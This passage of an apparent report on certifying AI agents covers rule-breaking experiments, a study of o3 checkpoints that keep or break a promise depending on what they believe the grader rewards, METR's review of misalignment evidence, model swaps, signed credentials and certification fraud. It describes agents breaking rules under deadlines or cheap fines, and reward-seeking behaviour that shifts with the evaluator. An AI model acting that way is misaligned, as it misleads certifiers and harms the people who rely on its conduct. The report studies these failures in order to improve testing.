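An agent that does not detect a test can still pass it and then misbehave in use, because small changes in its instructions can have large effects. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant in a simulated workplace chat. An employee wanted toner cartridges. An environmental regulation applied to purchases over $1,000, and only two of the five suppliers had the relevant certificate. Those two charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the others charged about $3,000 and delivered faster.

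The researchers varied the rule's wording and the fine's size and likelihood, running each combination 25 times. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Rule worded as a command | Same command, plus a small and unlikely fine | Rule worded as information, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% |
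| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

A certifier that tested only the plain command would have given five of these six models a perfect score. Telling Gemini 3 Flash about a $2,400 fine cut its compliance from 100 to 34 percent. The fine equaled the price difference between the cheapest certified and uncertified suppliers, and audits were unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. With a larger and more likely fine, the model went back to complying every time. Mentioning a penalty seems to have led it to weigh the expected fine against the savings instead of treating the rule as a prohibition.

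News about other companies also affected compliance. When the regulation was worded as information and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent after learning that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance, though the reduction was statistically significant for only two models.

A deadline lowered compliance more than any other pressure. With the same informational wording and small fine, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or less. Without the deadline, GPT-OSS-120B had complied at least 84 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user wanted fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, while three others stayed at zero.

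Okamoto and colleagues report overall compliance rates from 43.5 to 89.5 percent, but these averages are hard to interpret because in a third of the combinations behind them, the prompt told the assistant that using a certified supplier wasn't mandatory. Choosing a cheaper one was then arguably not a violation. The study also covers only one kind of purchase, and a single percentage based on 25 runs can easily be off by ten points. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Still, the drop for Gemini 3 Flash under a direct command is far too large to be chance.

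Real customers and employees mention deadlines every day. A certifier therefore needs to include deadlines in its tests, and the certificate needs to cover the instructions the agent runs on. A model's general reputation is a poor substitute for testing, because neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

### Models that follow the grader

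Training can teach a model to aim for high scores from whoever evaluates it. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that pursues its developers' goals and one that pursues high scores behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

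In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or their developers' wishes by changing what the models believed about each. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows only its developers' wishes, and break it more often if the model follows the grader.

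The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. It might look like the better model in a certification test that obviously rewards honesty.

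Højmark and colleagues first checked their method by training models to please a particular party, such as users or the grader, and confirming that the measurement identified the right one. But the o3 versions had received no safety training and were not the model that OpenAI released. The pattern also held for only some tasks, so the result doesn't show that agents on the market behave this way. It does give certifiers a reason to worry about companies that train agents on the certification test itself. Such training could make an agent obey the rule or teach it what the certifier rewards, and either could raise its score on that test.

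### METR's judgment of current methods

Anthropic has far better access to its models than an outside certifier would have, so its safety assessment is a good indication of what current methods can establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. The report lists as a limitation that the models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

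METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

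Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions.

Certifiers can count improper refunds, so whether an agent pays them is a much easier question than whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. But limited capability, which reassured METR, can't reassure the buyer of a refund agent, because the agent needs access to the payment system to do its job. And if METR can't confidently rule out hidden misalignment in a model after reading its developer's internal report, neither can a certifier that spends a few weeks on an agent built with that model. No one can currently establish enough to certify an agent as "trustworthy" without qualification.

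### A tuned model on a public ranking

A company can also submit a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an experimental version optimized for conversation. It mentioned this in the announcement, but many readers missed it. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena later ranked it. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from model providers, and changed its rules.

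The votes were real and the website had counted them correctly, but they were for a different product from the one customers used. A certifier can prevent this by testing the agent that customers use instead of one the company supplies, though the underlying model may still change after certification.

Private practice runs are harder to prevent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If a company did the same with a refund agent, and each variant broke the rules in 0.1 percent of conversations, a single variant would have a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without a violation. If the results were independent, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one of the 27 did so, and the company could submit only that result. The 3/n limit would not apply, because it assumes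 a single attempt. A certifier can fix this by running a fresh test on the chosen variant or by publishing every attempt.

### Unannounced tests and samples from real use

In an unannounced test, the certifier acts as a mystery shopper and reaches the agent through the same website as any customer, so the company can't switch to a special version or prepare its staff. Such a test would have exposed the difference between Meta's two models. But a model may still behave differently than it would with a real customer, because it can react to anything artificial in the conversation.

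Certifiers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one, so that the customer's words are genuine. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like such conversations seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. The method is also harder to apply to an agent that uses tools, because the certifier has to simulate the payment system and the customer's next response.

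Sampling finished conversations at random from live use avoids the problem of resemblance. METR (2026) used a cruder version of this evidence in a March review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, relying partly on the absence of a major incident during weeks of public use. The 3/n limit applies to a random sample if reviewers recognize every violation. If they recognize only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(nd). For example, if reviewers who catch 60 percent of violations find none in 5,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1 percent.

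Reviewers may do fairly well at spotting some kinds of violation. When the assistant in the purchasing study broke the rule, it mentioned the rule in 96 percent of cases. It gave no such clue in the other 4 percent, and two of the most compliant models had the highest share of these silent violations. Reviewing 5,000 conversations at five minutes each would also take one person more than 400 hours. Software could do a first pass, but its mistakes would then count toward d as well. Customers may object to strangers reading their conversations, and a new agent has no conversations to sample.

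A random sample also contains few difficult cases. If one conversation in 200 includes an improper refund request, 5,000 conversations contain only 25 of them. Even if the agent refused all 25, it might still grant about one in ten such requests in use. That would do little harm while improper requests are rare, but a great deal if fraudsters heard that the agent was easy to persuade.

Simulated attacks and live samples therefore measure different things, and a certifier needs both. It could also compare their results. If an agent grants 0.1 percent of improper requests in simulations and 2 percent of similar ones in live use, the simulations are misleading, whether because the agent recognizes them or because real customers are more persuasive. If the certifier published both rates, readers could see directly how well its test predicts conduct.

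### Marks that claim less

The other remedy is to certify something that depends less on the model's behavior. A company can program its payment system to require a person's approval for any refund over $200, and for every refund once the day's total reaches $5,000. The system enforces these limits whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test, is under a deadline or has been deceived.

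An inspector would have to read the code as well as test it, because even ordinary code can behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did. The inspector would also have to confirm that the agent has no other way to pay. Both tasks are well defined, and two competent inspectors should reach the same answer.

A mark for such limits wouldn't mean that the agent refuses improper requests. The agent could still pay 62 improper refunds of $80 in a day before reaching the $5,000 limit. But the company, its bank and its insurer would know the most the company could lose in a day, which they couldn't learn from any number of clean conversations. Customers would learn less from the mark, because a cap on payments doesn't protect them if the agent refuses a legitimate refund.

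No simple program can check whether advice is misleading or an answer is fair, so a mark that covers these qualities has to rest on tests and samples. The mark can at least state what the certifier measured, such as "no violations in 5,000 simulated conversations, including urgent requests, in November 2026", though this is far less appealing on a website than "trustworthy AI".

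## Tying the mark to the agent that earned it

A certificate applies to the agent that the certifier tested, so people relying on it need to know that they are dealing with that agent. A badge image can't show this, because anyone can copy it. A link from the badge to the certifier's register is better, since people can confirm that the company is listed, but the register doesn't show which program is answering them. Digital signatures solve part of this problem.

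### How a signed credential works

A digital signature uses two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can sign with it. If the certifier and the agent each have a pair of keys, a mark can work as follows:

1. The certifier writes a statement containing the agent's name, version, scope, expiry date and public key, and signs it.
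2. The agent sends this credential to the reader, such as a store's software. The software checks the certifier's signature, which fails if anyone has changed a single character.
3. The software sends the agent a random number to sign, and checks the result against the public key in the credential. A thief who has copied the credential but lacks the private key fails here.
4. The software checks that the credential covers the task and hasn't expired, and asks the certifier's server whether it has been revoked.

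In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) gives a sample credential from his company, MolTrust. In it, a bank lets a shopping agent place orders at one store from June 1 to September 1, 2026, up to 20 times an hour and only during the day. If the revocation server is unreachable, MolTrust's system refuses the agent. Web browsers have often let the user through instead, so an attacker who blocked the server could keep using a revoked certificate.

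The sample covers what the agent may do, but a certifier could sign a claim about conduct in the same way. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, however careless the certifier was. Li and Xia (2026) point out in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* that it doesn't establish that the statement is true or complete.

A company can also misuse its private key by giving it to an agent that nobody has tested. Signing the random number proves only that the agent has access to the key, so the untested agent would pass this check.

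### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is the main form of signed identity now in use for agents on the web. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. Each request from the agent carries that address and a signature, and the website fetches the key to check the signature. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Major works at Google. The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, made their proposal a working-group draft on September 1, 2026.

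Several large companies already use it. OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, according to the security company CHEQ, and since May Shopify has given signed agents higher request limits. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents" for those that act for individual users. Its competitor Akamai is working with OpenAI and Amazon on the same protocol. Google announced in May that some of its agents were starting to sign. According to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google still signs only some of their requests, considers the feature experimental, and advises websites to keep checking internet addresses as well.

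Such a signature ties a request to a web address, though people often describe it as proof of who operates the agent. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether the agent is benign. If the address is agent.bot.goog, a website can conclude that the agent is Google's, because Google has published that address as its own. If the website doesn't know who owns the address, it can conclude only that it is dealing with the same party as last time, and an operator with a bad record can set up a new address.

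Under the draft, a minimal signature covers only the website's name, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires. The recommended maximum is 24 hours. The draft also defines no way to revoke a key. An operator can remove a stolen key from the published list, but websites may accept it until they next refresh their copies.

Many agents won't sign at all. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) notes that some agents work inside the user's own browser, where they may look just like an ordinary logged-in customer to a website. He therefore recommends limits on consequential actions, such as spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the user, whether or not an agent identifies itself.

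A certifier could build on Web Bot Auth by putting the agent's web address in its signed credential. A store would then check the request against the address, and the address against the credential. This would stop one agent from using another's mark, but the store would still depend on the certifier to be honest and to keep its key secure.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

Websites have used signed certificates since the 1990s, and the worst failures of those certificates came from the issuers. In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't tell the public. In late August, an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys.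 Investigators later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which allowed someone to read supposedly private traffic.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. Before the removal, browsers accepted its signature for any website, including sites that had never dealt with it. A store that accepts marks from 20 certifiers takes a similar risk, because a thief needs only the least protected of their 20 keys.

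Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to the logs, but nobody can delete them unnoticed. An issuer submits each certificate and gets back a signed receipt, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without one. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, though they don't prevent it from being issued. In 2015, they helped Google find that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for Google's domains without permission. Browsers later gradually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, and in 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new ones from Entrust, another large issuer, after repeated compliance failures.

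A public log of AI marks would have similar benefits. A company could spot a credential that someone had obtained in its name, and researchers could see how many marks each certifier issued and revoked. But Google knew at once that it hadn't asked Symantec for those certificates, whereas nobody can tell from a log entry whether an agent really refuses improper refunds. Someone would still have to test claims about the agent's conduct.

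The browser makers' power to drop an issuer may be harder to reproduce. A few browser makers serve nearly all web users, so an issuer they stop trusting has almost nothing left to sell. Shopify, Cloudflare and the payment networks could do the same to a careless AI certifier, but first they would have to require marks and agree to act on evidence against the issuers.

### Nikon's signed pictures

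A signature can also mislead when nobody has stolen a key. In 2025, Nikon began issuing certificates that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, so that viewers could check where a picture came from. A photographer then found a way to use the camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign an image the camera hadn't taken. In September, Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates.

The flaw let false images carry mathematically valid signatures that looked like any other, so honest photographers lost their certificates too. The same could happen to a mark for AI agents if many agents share a flawed component. The certifier would then have to choose between leaving some false marks in use and revoking the marks of companies that had done nothing wrong.

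### Detecting a swapped model

A camera stays much the same from day to day, but a company can change its agent's model, instructions or tools the day after certification. Some agents also build up a memory that affects what they do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model.

Most companies also rent their models from a provider, and the provider can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 combinations of unofficial reseller and well-known model, and 11 failed an identity check. One Google model answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Measured harmfulness ranged from below the official level to almost twice as high.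 The three resellers in the test were popular, but they didn't document where their access came from, and anonymous individuals run most such services. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence about providers that operate openly.

The usual way to detect a swap is to compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. But answers can also differ for innocent reasons, such as extra instructions that the provider adds to every request.

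Wang and colleagues instead identify a model by the tools it chooses. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record its choice 50 times in each of 20 situations. The test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 models. When honest providers added their own instructions, it wrongly flagged them 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 and 53 percent for two tests based on text.

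If only the developer can run a model, the trusted copy is the developer's own service, so this comparison can't reveal that the developer has changed the model. A certifier could instead record the agent's choices on the day of certification and compare them with later ones. But a test that ignores changes in the instructions will also miss harmful changes, and the purchasing experiments showed how much a few words can alter an agent's compliance.

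A provider might also swap models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, and counts the unusually surprising ones. An audit uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. When a different model answered 10 percent of the requests, the method detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, though, it almost never detected a swap to the previous release of the same model, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

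At that price, a certifier could run the audit daily for 90 days for under $15. However, the false-alarm rate reached 6.9 percent for one honest service, which would mean about six false alarms in that time. An alarm is therefore a reason to test again before revoking the mark. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it works only for models that anyone can download.

### Hardware that reports what is running

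Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't alter. When the program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code, a short number that changes if the code does, and signs a report containing it. Whoever receives the report compares the fingerprint with that of the certified version. Engineers call this remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware maker and on an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints.

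In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe content. When they tampered with the guardrail's code or the answers, the attestation checks caught it every time. The sealed area made the system about a third slower on average.

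The proof covered the guardrail but not the agent behind it. The developer's own agent loaded later, without a fingerprint, and the language model ran on another company's servers. One of the guardrails caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content in the test. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can practice getting past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

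Attestation could cover more if the model also ran in the sealed area. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another approach, which aims to prove that a particular model produced a particular output. Either method could reveal a change since certification, but neither would settle whether the mark should survive it.

### Ninety days of weekly updates

Suppose a refund agent complies with the rules when it receives a 90-day certificate, and its maker updates the agent every seven days. The agent then gets 12 updates before the certificate expires. Three are large, such as a new model or tool, and each has a 5 percent chance of introducing a fault that makes the agent break the rules. The other nine are small, with a 1 percent chance each. All these figures are invented.

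As in earlier examples, a full inspection costs $30,000 and catches 80 percent of faults before release. The company's own automated tests cost $1,000 per update. They catch 80 percent of the faults in small updates but only 40 percent in large ones, because old tests don't cover a new tool. This example assumes that nobody finds a fault after release. The table compares three rules, and the costs include the first inspection.

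| Rule | Checks on updates | Cost | Chance the agent still complies on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the version | Full inspection of all 12 | $390,000 | 95% |
| Certify the update process | Company's own tests of all 12 | $42,000 | 90% |
| Expire the mark on any material change | Full inspection of the three large ones | $120,000 | 89% |

With no checks on updates at all, the chance would be 78 percent.

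Certifying each version gives the reader the clearest claim, but it would cost about $1.6 million a year, more than the $1 million the mark was worth in the earlier example. The company could avoid the expense by not updating the agent for 90 days, but that would leave known security holes open. The rule is better suited to code that rarely changes, such as a cap on payments.

Certifying the update process is cheap but depends on the company's honesty. A company that skips its tests saves $12,000, and the chance of compliance falls to 78 percent while the mark looks the same. The certifier can prevent this by running the tests itself, with cases the company hasn't seen.

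If the mark expires on any material change, someone has to decide which changes are material. A company facing a $30,000 inspection has a reason to call every change small. Size is also a poor guide, since adding one sentence to the instructions can lead an agent to break a rule. A workable policy could treat every change of model, tool or permission as material, and use a test to determine whether a change to the instructions is material.

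The best choice is probably for the certifier to fully inspect the large updates and run automated tests on the small ones. This costs $129,000, a third of the price of fully inspecting every update, and the agent is just as likely to comply on day 90 (95 percent).

A fixed expiry date is still useful, because missed faults accumulate. If the mark expired only after a material change, the 89 percent would fall to about 60 percent after a year. The maximum lifetime of website certificates is being cut for a similar reason. It fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 days in 2029, partly because browsers can't rely on revocation.

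None of these rules helps if the agent changes without an update. To guard against silent model swaps, the company can contract for a fixed version and the certifier can test for them. Changes in the agent's memory are harder to control. Chan and colleagues suggest that claims about an agent's future behavior could become outdated the longer it operates, but they leave open when a certifier should revoke them. A certifier could at least test a copy of the agent with the memory it has built up in use.

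### Evidence that readers can recompute

A certifier could reduce the need for trust by linking the credential to the test conversations and the grading program, so that any reader could recompute the result. Recomputing it would expose arithmetic mistakes and lenient grading, but it wouldn't show that the conversations came from the certified agent or that the certifier had published all of them.

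Kroehl proposes recomputation for a different purpose, to check whether the operators of a shared network follow their own admission rules. Readers would recompute five conditions from published data, including that at least 101 separate parties rely on the rules and that none has more than 10 percent of the voting weight. None of these conditions covers how an agent behaves. The network is also far from this size, with only dozens of registered agents.

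Private data is an obstacle to any such scheme. A sample of real refund conversations contains names, purchases and complaints, so a certifier can't simply publish it. Kroehl plans to let verifiers see private data under contract at first, and later to use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. He hasn't built the second stage. Attested hardware could also run the tests and sign the score while keeping the conversations secret, but readers would have to trust the hardware maker and whoever chose the conversations.

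Tests also lose their value once companies can train their agents on them. A certifier can publish a fingerprint of its secret tests before an inspection and release the tests after retiring them. Readers could then confirm that the certifier hadn't changed the tests after seeing the results. But if it retires its tests every 90 days, the agent will have had 12 updates by the time anyone can check.

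## Finding and punishing false marks

A signed credential shows which agent holds a mark, but somebody still has to catch the companies that hold one falsely. Whether cheating is profitable depends largely on the chance of being caught and the loss that follows. The earlier examples used invented values for both.

Organic food is a good source of real cases of false marks. Organic grain sells for more than ordinary grain but looks the same, and a buyer can't see how the farmer grew it. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* points out that the label is the public's only assurance.

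### The Constant grain fraud

From 2010 to 2017, a Missouri businessman named Randy Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain as organic, mostly for animal feed. Over 90 percent of it was falsely labeled. His 2016 sales equaled about 7 percent of all comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8 percent of the organic soybeans, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa.

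Constant used genuine certificates to commit fraud. One of his companies held certificates from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) for fields in Missouri and Nebraska, and another sold the grain, according to Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme*. He told customers that the grain came from the certified fields. But he bought most of it from other farmers, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty* (2020) shows. Some of the grain came from certified fields sprayed with prohibited chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and ordinary grain.

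Certifiers inspect organic farms every year, so Constant's fields should have had about seven inspections during the fraud. But an inspector who visits a certified field learns nothing about grain grown in someone else's field. Comparing his sales with his land would have been more useful, because at 100 bushels an acre he would have needed roughly 15,000 acres to grow what he sold in a typical year.

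The trade magazine *The Organic & Non-GMO Report* was the first news outlet to expose him, according to Roseboro (2021), in *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report*. Prosecutors credited the USDA's inspector general and the FBI with uncovering the fraud and did not mention a routine inspection.

Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $128 million. In August 2019, a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison. He died days later by apparent suicide (Food Logistics, *Fraud Iowa Grain Seller Sentenced to 10 years in Prison Found Dead*). Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received sentences of 3, 20 and 24 months, and each had to forfeit $1 million. A fourth supplier received nearly two years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison*).

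### The 2024 organic rule

The USDA has since tightened its regulations through *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a rule that took full effect on March 19, 2024. Every organic shipment into the country now needs an import certificate stating its origin, quantity and type. More businesses between farm and shop, such as brokers, need certification. Companies must keep records that let an inspector trace a product back to its source, and inspectors must check that an operation hasn't sold more than it grew or bought. Certifiers must also inspect at least 5 percent of their operations unannounced each year.

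Constant's grain was American, so import certificates wouldn't have stopped him, although the checks on brokers and quantities might have. Most of the evidence about the rule's effect concerns imports. In 2025, 95 percent of import certificates matched customs filings, according to *National Organic Program (NOP) Update for the National Organic Standards Board* (Tucker, 2026). The program reported in fall 2024 that 85 percent of imports were compliant, according to the Cornucopia Institute. Importers have evidently become better at filing the paperwork, but dishonest importers can file it too.

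The rule has also helped officials find some violations. USDA's *Organic Insider* reports that irregular import data led them to two companies that had sold Chinese products as organic without the required certificates, and that one company's supplier lost its certification. Another issue describes how officials at the port of Long Beach sampled pea protein they considered high-risk and turned away more than 21 tons, some because it contained a prohibited substance and some because it lacked valid papers. Tucker reports that 12,000 metric tons of imports went to the conventional market instead of the organic one in 2025. This is less than a third of what Constant sold in an average year.

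None of this shows whether fraud has become rarer. Complaints hardly changed, from 732 in 2023 to 755 in fiscal 2025, and their number depends on how willing people are to complain. The program began enforcing importer certification only in July 2025, according to CSCB's *USDA Agricultural Marketing Service*, a notice for Canadian customs brokers. Testing random samples of organic goods every year would give a better answer, though a chemical test can't detect every violation. In a separate Iowa fraud, a man received 33 months in prison for selling grain as organic after using prohibited treated seed, among other violations (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*). A test of the harvested grain might well have missed the use of treated seed.

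### Copied marks

Other sellers print a mark they never earned. UL counted 3.8 million seized products with counterfeit UL marks in 2019 (*Brand Protection 2019 year in review*, 2020), up from 3.6 million in 2018 (*Brand Protection*, 2019). Over the same period, the number of online listings it had removed rose from 8,370 to 86,783. UL attributes the increase in removals to its expanded online enforcement, so the increase is weak evidence that counterfeiting grew.

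About 20 billion genuine UL marks enter the market each year, according to an old estimate in Industry Today's *Taking Counterfeiters To Task*. The 2019 seizures equal about one for every 5,000 of those, but nobody knows how many counterfeits get through. In May 2026, CPSC, the product-safety regulator, asked the public how common counterfeit marks are (ANSI's *CPSC Seeks Public Input on Counterfeit Certification Marks* (2026)). American customs officers seized nearly 79 million counterfeit items in fiscal 2025, according to HSToday's *CBP Urges Caution Against Counterfeit Products During Holiday Shopping Season*, but that total includes clothing and toys of every brand, so it doesn't show how common counterfeit marks are either.

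A copied mark is usually easier to expose than one obtained by deceit, because the certifier can check whether it ever approved the product. But a copied mark can still fool a buyer who checks only the number on the label. UL Solutions warned about protective chainsaw chaps that carried the file number of a real manufacturer that hadn't made them. If a company has obtained its mark by deceit, as Constant did, even the certifier's own records show the mark as valid. To catch cheating among the wire manufacturers it certifies, UL buys samples on the market and uses secret shoppers. UL has terminated certifications after some of the resulting investigations.

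Companies also extend a genuine mark to products it doesn't cover. *Keeping Promises* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) describes how ICCS imported 56,616 butane canisters bearing the UL mark when UL had approved only another line from the same manufacturer. Customs seized 29,008 of them. ICCS argued that the two lines corresponded and that UL had later approved the imported one, but a federal appeals court ruled that the mark was counterfeit when the goods arrived. A company that puts its AI badge on a second, uncertified agent would be doing much the same thing.

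Copied AI badges should be easy to find, since software can search websites for the image and check each agent advertised with it against the certifier's register. Punishing the sellers is harder, because a seller who loses only a listing can post another. CPSC sent nearly 90,000 takedown notices to third-party sellers in 2025, for safety problems of all kinds, according to EconoTimes' *CPSC Casts Counterfeit Safety Marks as a Trade Fraud Risk* (2026).

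### Legal tools against false bearers

American trademark law recognizes certification marks, which an owner lets others use if their products or services meet a standard. The owner can ask customs to seize falsely marked imports, and can sue for court orders and damages. Customs officers can't seize an AI agent, so an AI certifier would have to rely on the courts.

Certifiers have difficulty proving a financial loss because companies that falsely display their marks rarely take sales from them. For counterfeit marks, courts can therefore award between $1,000 and $200,000 per type of product without proof of loss, or up to $2 million if the violation was willful. Space Chariot claimed that its hoverboards were UL-certified before UL had certified any hoverboard, and a court awarded UL $1 million. In another case described by Heavner and Segers, UL won $500,000 from a company that had sold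 butane canisters with an unauthorized mark. The award was about four times the company's admitted profit.

A certifier can also lose its mark's registration. Anyone harmed by the mark can ask for cancellation if the certifier doesn't control its use, sells the kind of goods it certifies, or refuses to certify goods that meet the standard. Heavner and Segers therefore advise certifiers to seek court orders even against violators that eventually stop. But cancellation would also hurt those who use the mark honestly, because it would make the mark easier to copy.

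Trademark law works less well against a company that deceived its certifier, because the company had permission to use the mark. The law is clearer once the certifier withdraws that permission. In 2018, a halal meat certifier withdrew permission from a company that had stopped sending production reports, and a court ordered the company to stop using packaging with the mark. The certifier had to post a $95,000 bond to cover the company's losses if the order proved wrong.

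Before a mark is withdrawn, the more useful tools are contracts, fraud law and consumer-protection law. A certification contract can provide for fee refunds, retests at the bearer's expense and an agreed payment for cheating, though American courts won't enforce a payment far out of proportion to the expected harm. Regulators can act against deceptive claims, as the FTC did over false claims of membership in a privacy scheme. Competitors can sue for false advertising, and those that paid to comply have a good reason to.

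Suspension can also lead to closer supervision. Tucker describes a farm that gave up its organic certificate but kept selling its products as organic. It paid a penalty and returned under a settlement that allows faster enforcement if it breaks the rules again.

### How often schemes withdraw marks

The table compares withdrawal rates. The organic percentages are rough because they divide USDA's count of withdrawals in fiscal 2019 by the number of operations certified in January 2025. That number, 47,566, comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025).

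| Scheme | Number withdrawn | Approximate share per year |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seal | 2 revoked in ten years | 0.01% |
| USDA organic, revocations | 14 in fiscal 2019 | 0.03% |
| USDA organic, suspensions | 595 in fiscal 2019 | 1.3% |
| Laboratories recognized by the FCC | 23 dropped or refused in about a year | 4% |

A low revocation rate can mean that nearly all bearers comply or that nobody is checking. TRUSTe's rate was very low even though more than 5 percent of its members' sites were untrustworthy. A high rate can have causes unrelated to cheating, such as the FCC's ban on laboratories with certain owners.

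Counts of organic suspensions are ambiguous too. Suspensions rose from 294 in fiscal 2017 (USDA) to 548 in fiscal 2018 (USDA), while revocations fell from 17 to 16. Serious fraud probably didn't almost double in a year, so a change in enforcement or record-keeping is more likely. Some cases may be largely administrative. For example, USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* (2025) lists a Pennsylvania food company that settled its case by agreeing to answer its certifier's requests for information on time and undergo a full inspection.

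The withdrawal rate for cheating equals the share of bearers that cheat multiplied by the chance of catching each one. A rate of 1 percent could mean that 2 percent cheat and half of them are caught, or that 20 percent cheat and one in 20 is caught. Inspecting a random sample of bearers is the best way to tell these cases apart.

### A rough estimate of detection and loss

Constant's fraud lasted about seven years, which suggests a yearly detection chance of one in seven, or 14 percent. But one case is very weak evidence. If the chance is the same every year, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.4 to 40 percent. The case also probably overstates the usual chance, because undiscovered frauds are missing from the record and Constant, who sold 7 percent of the country's organic corn, was more conspicuous than most cheats.

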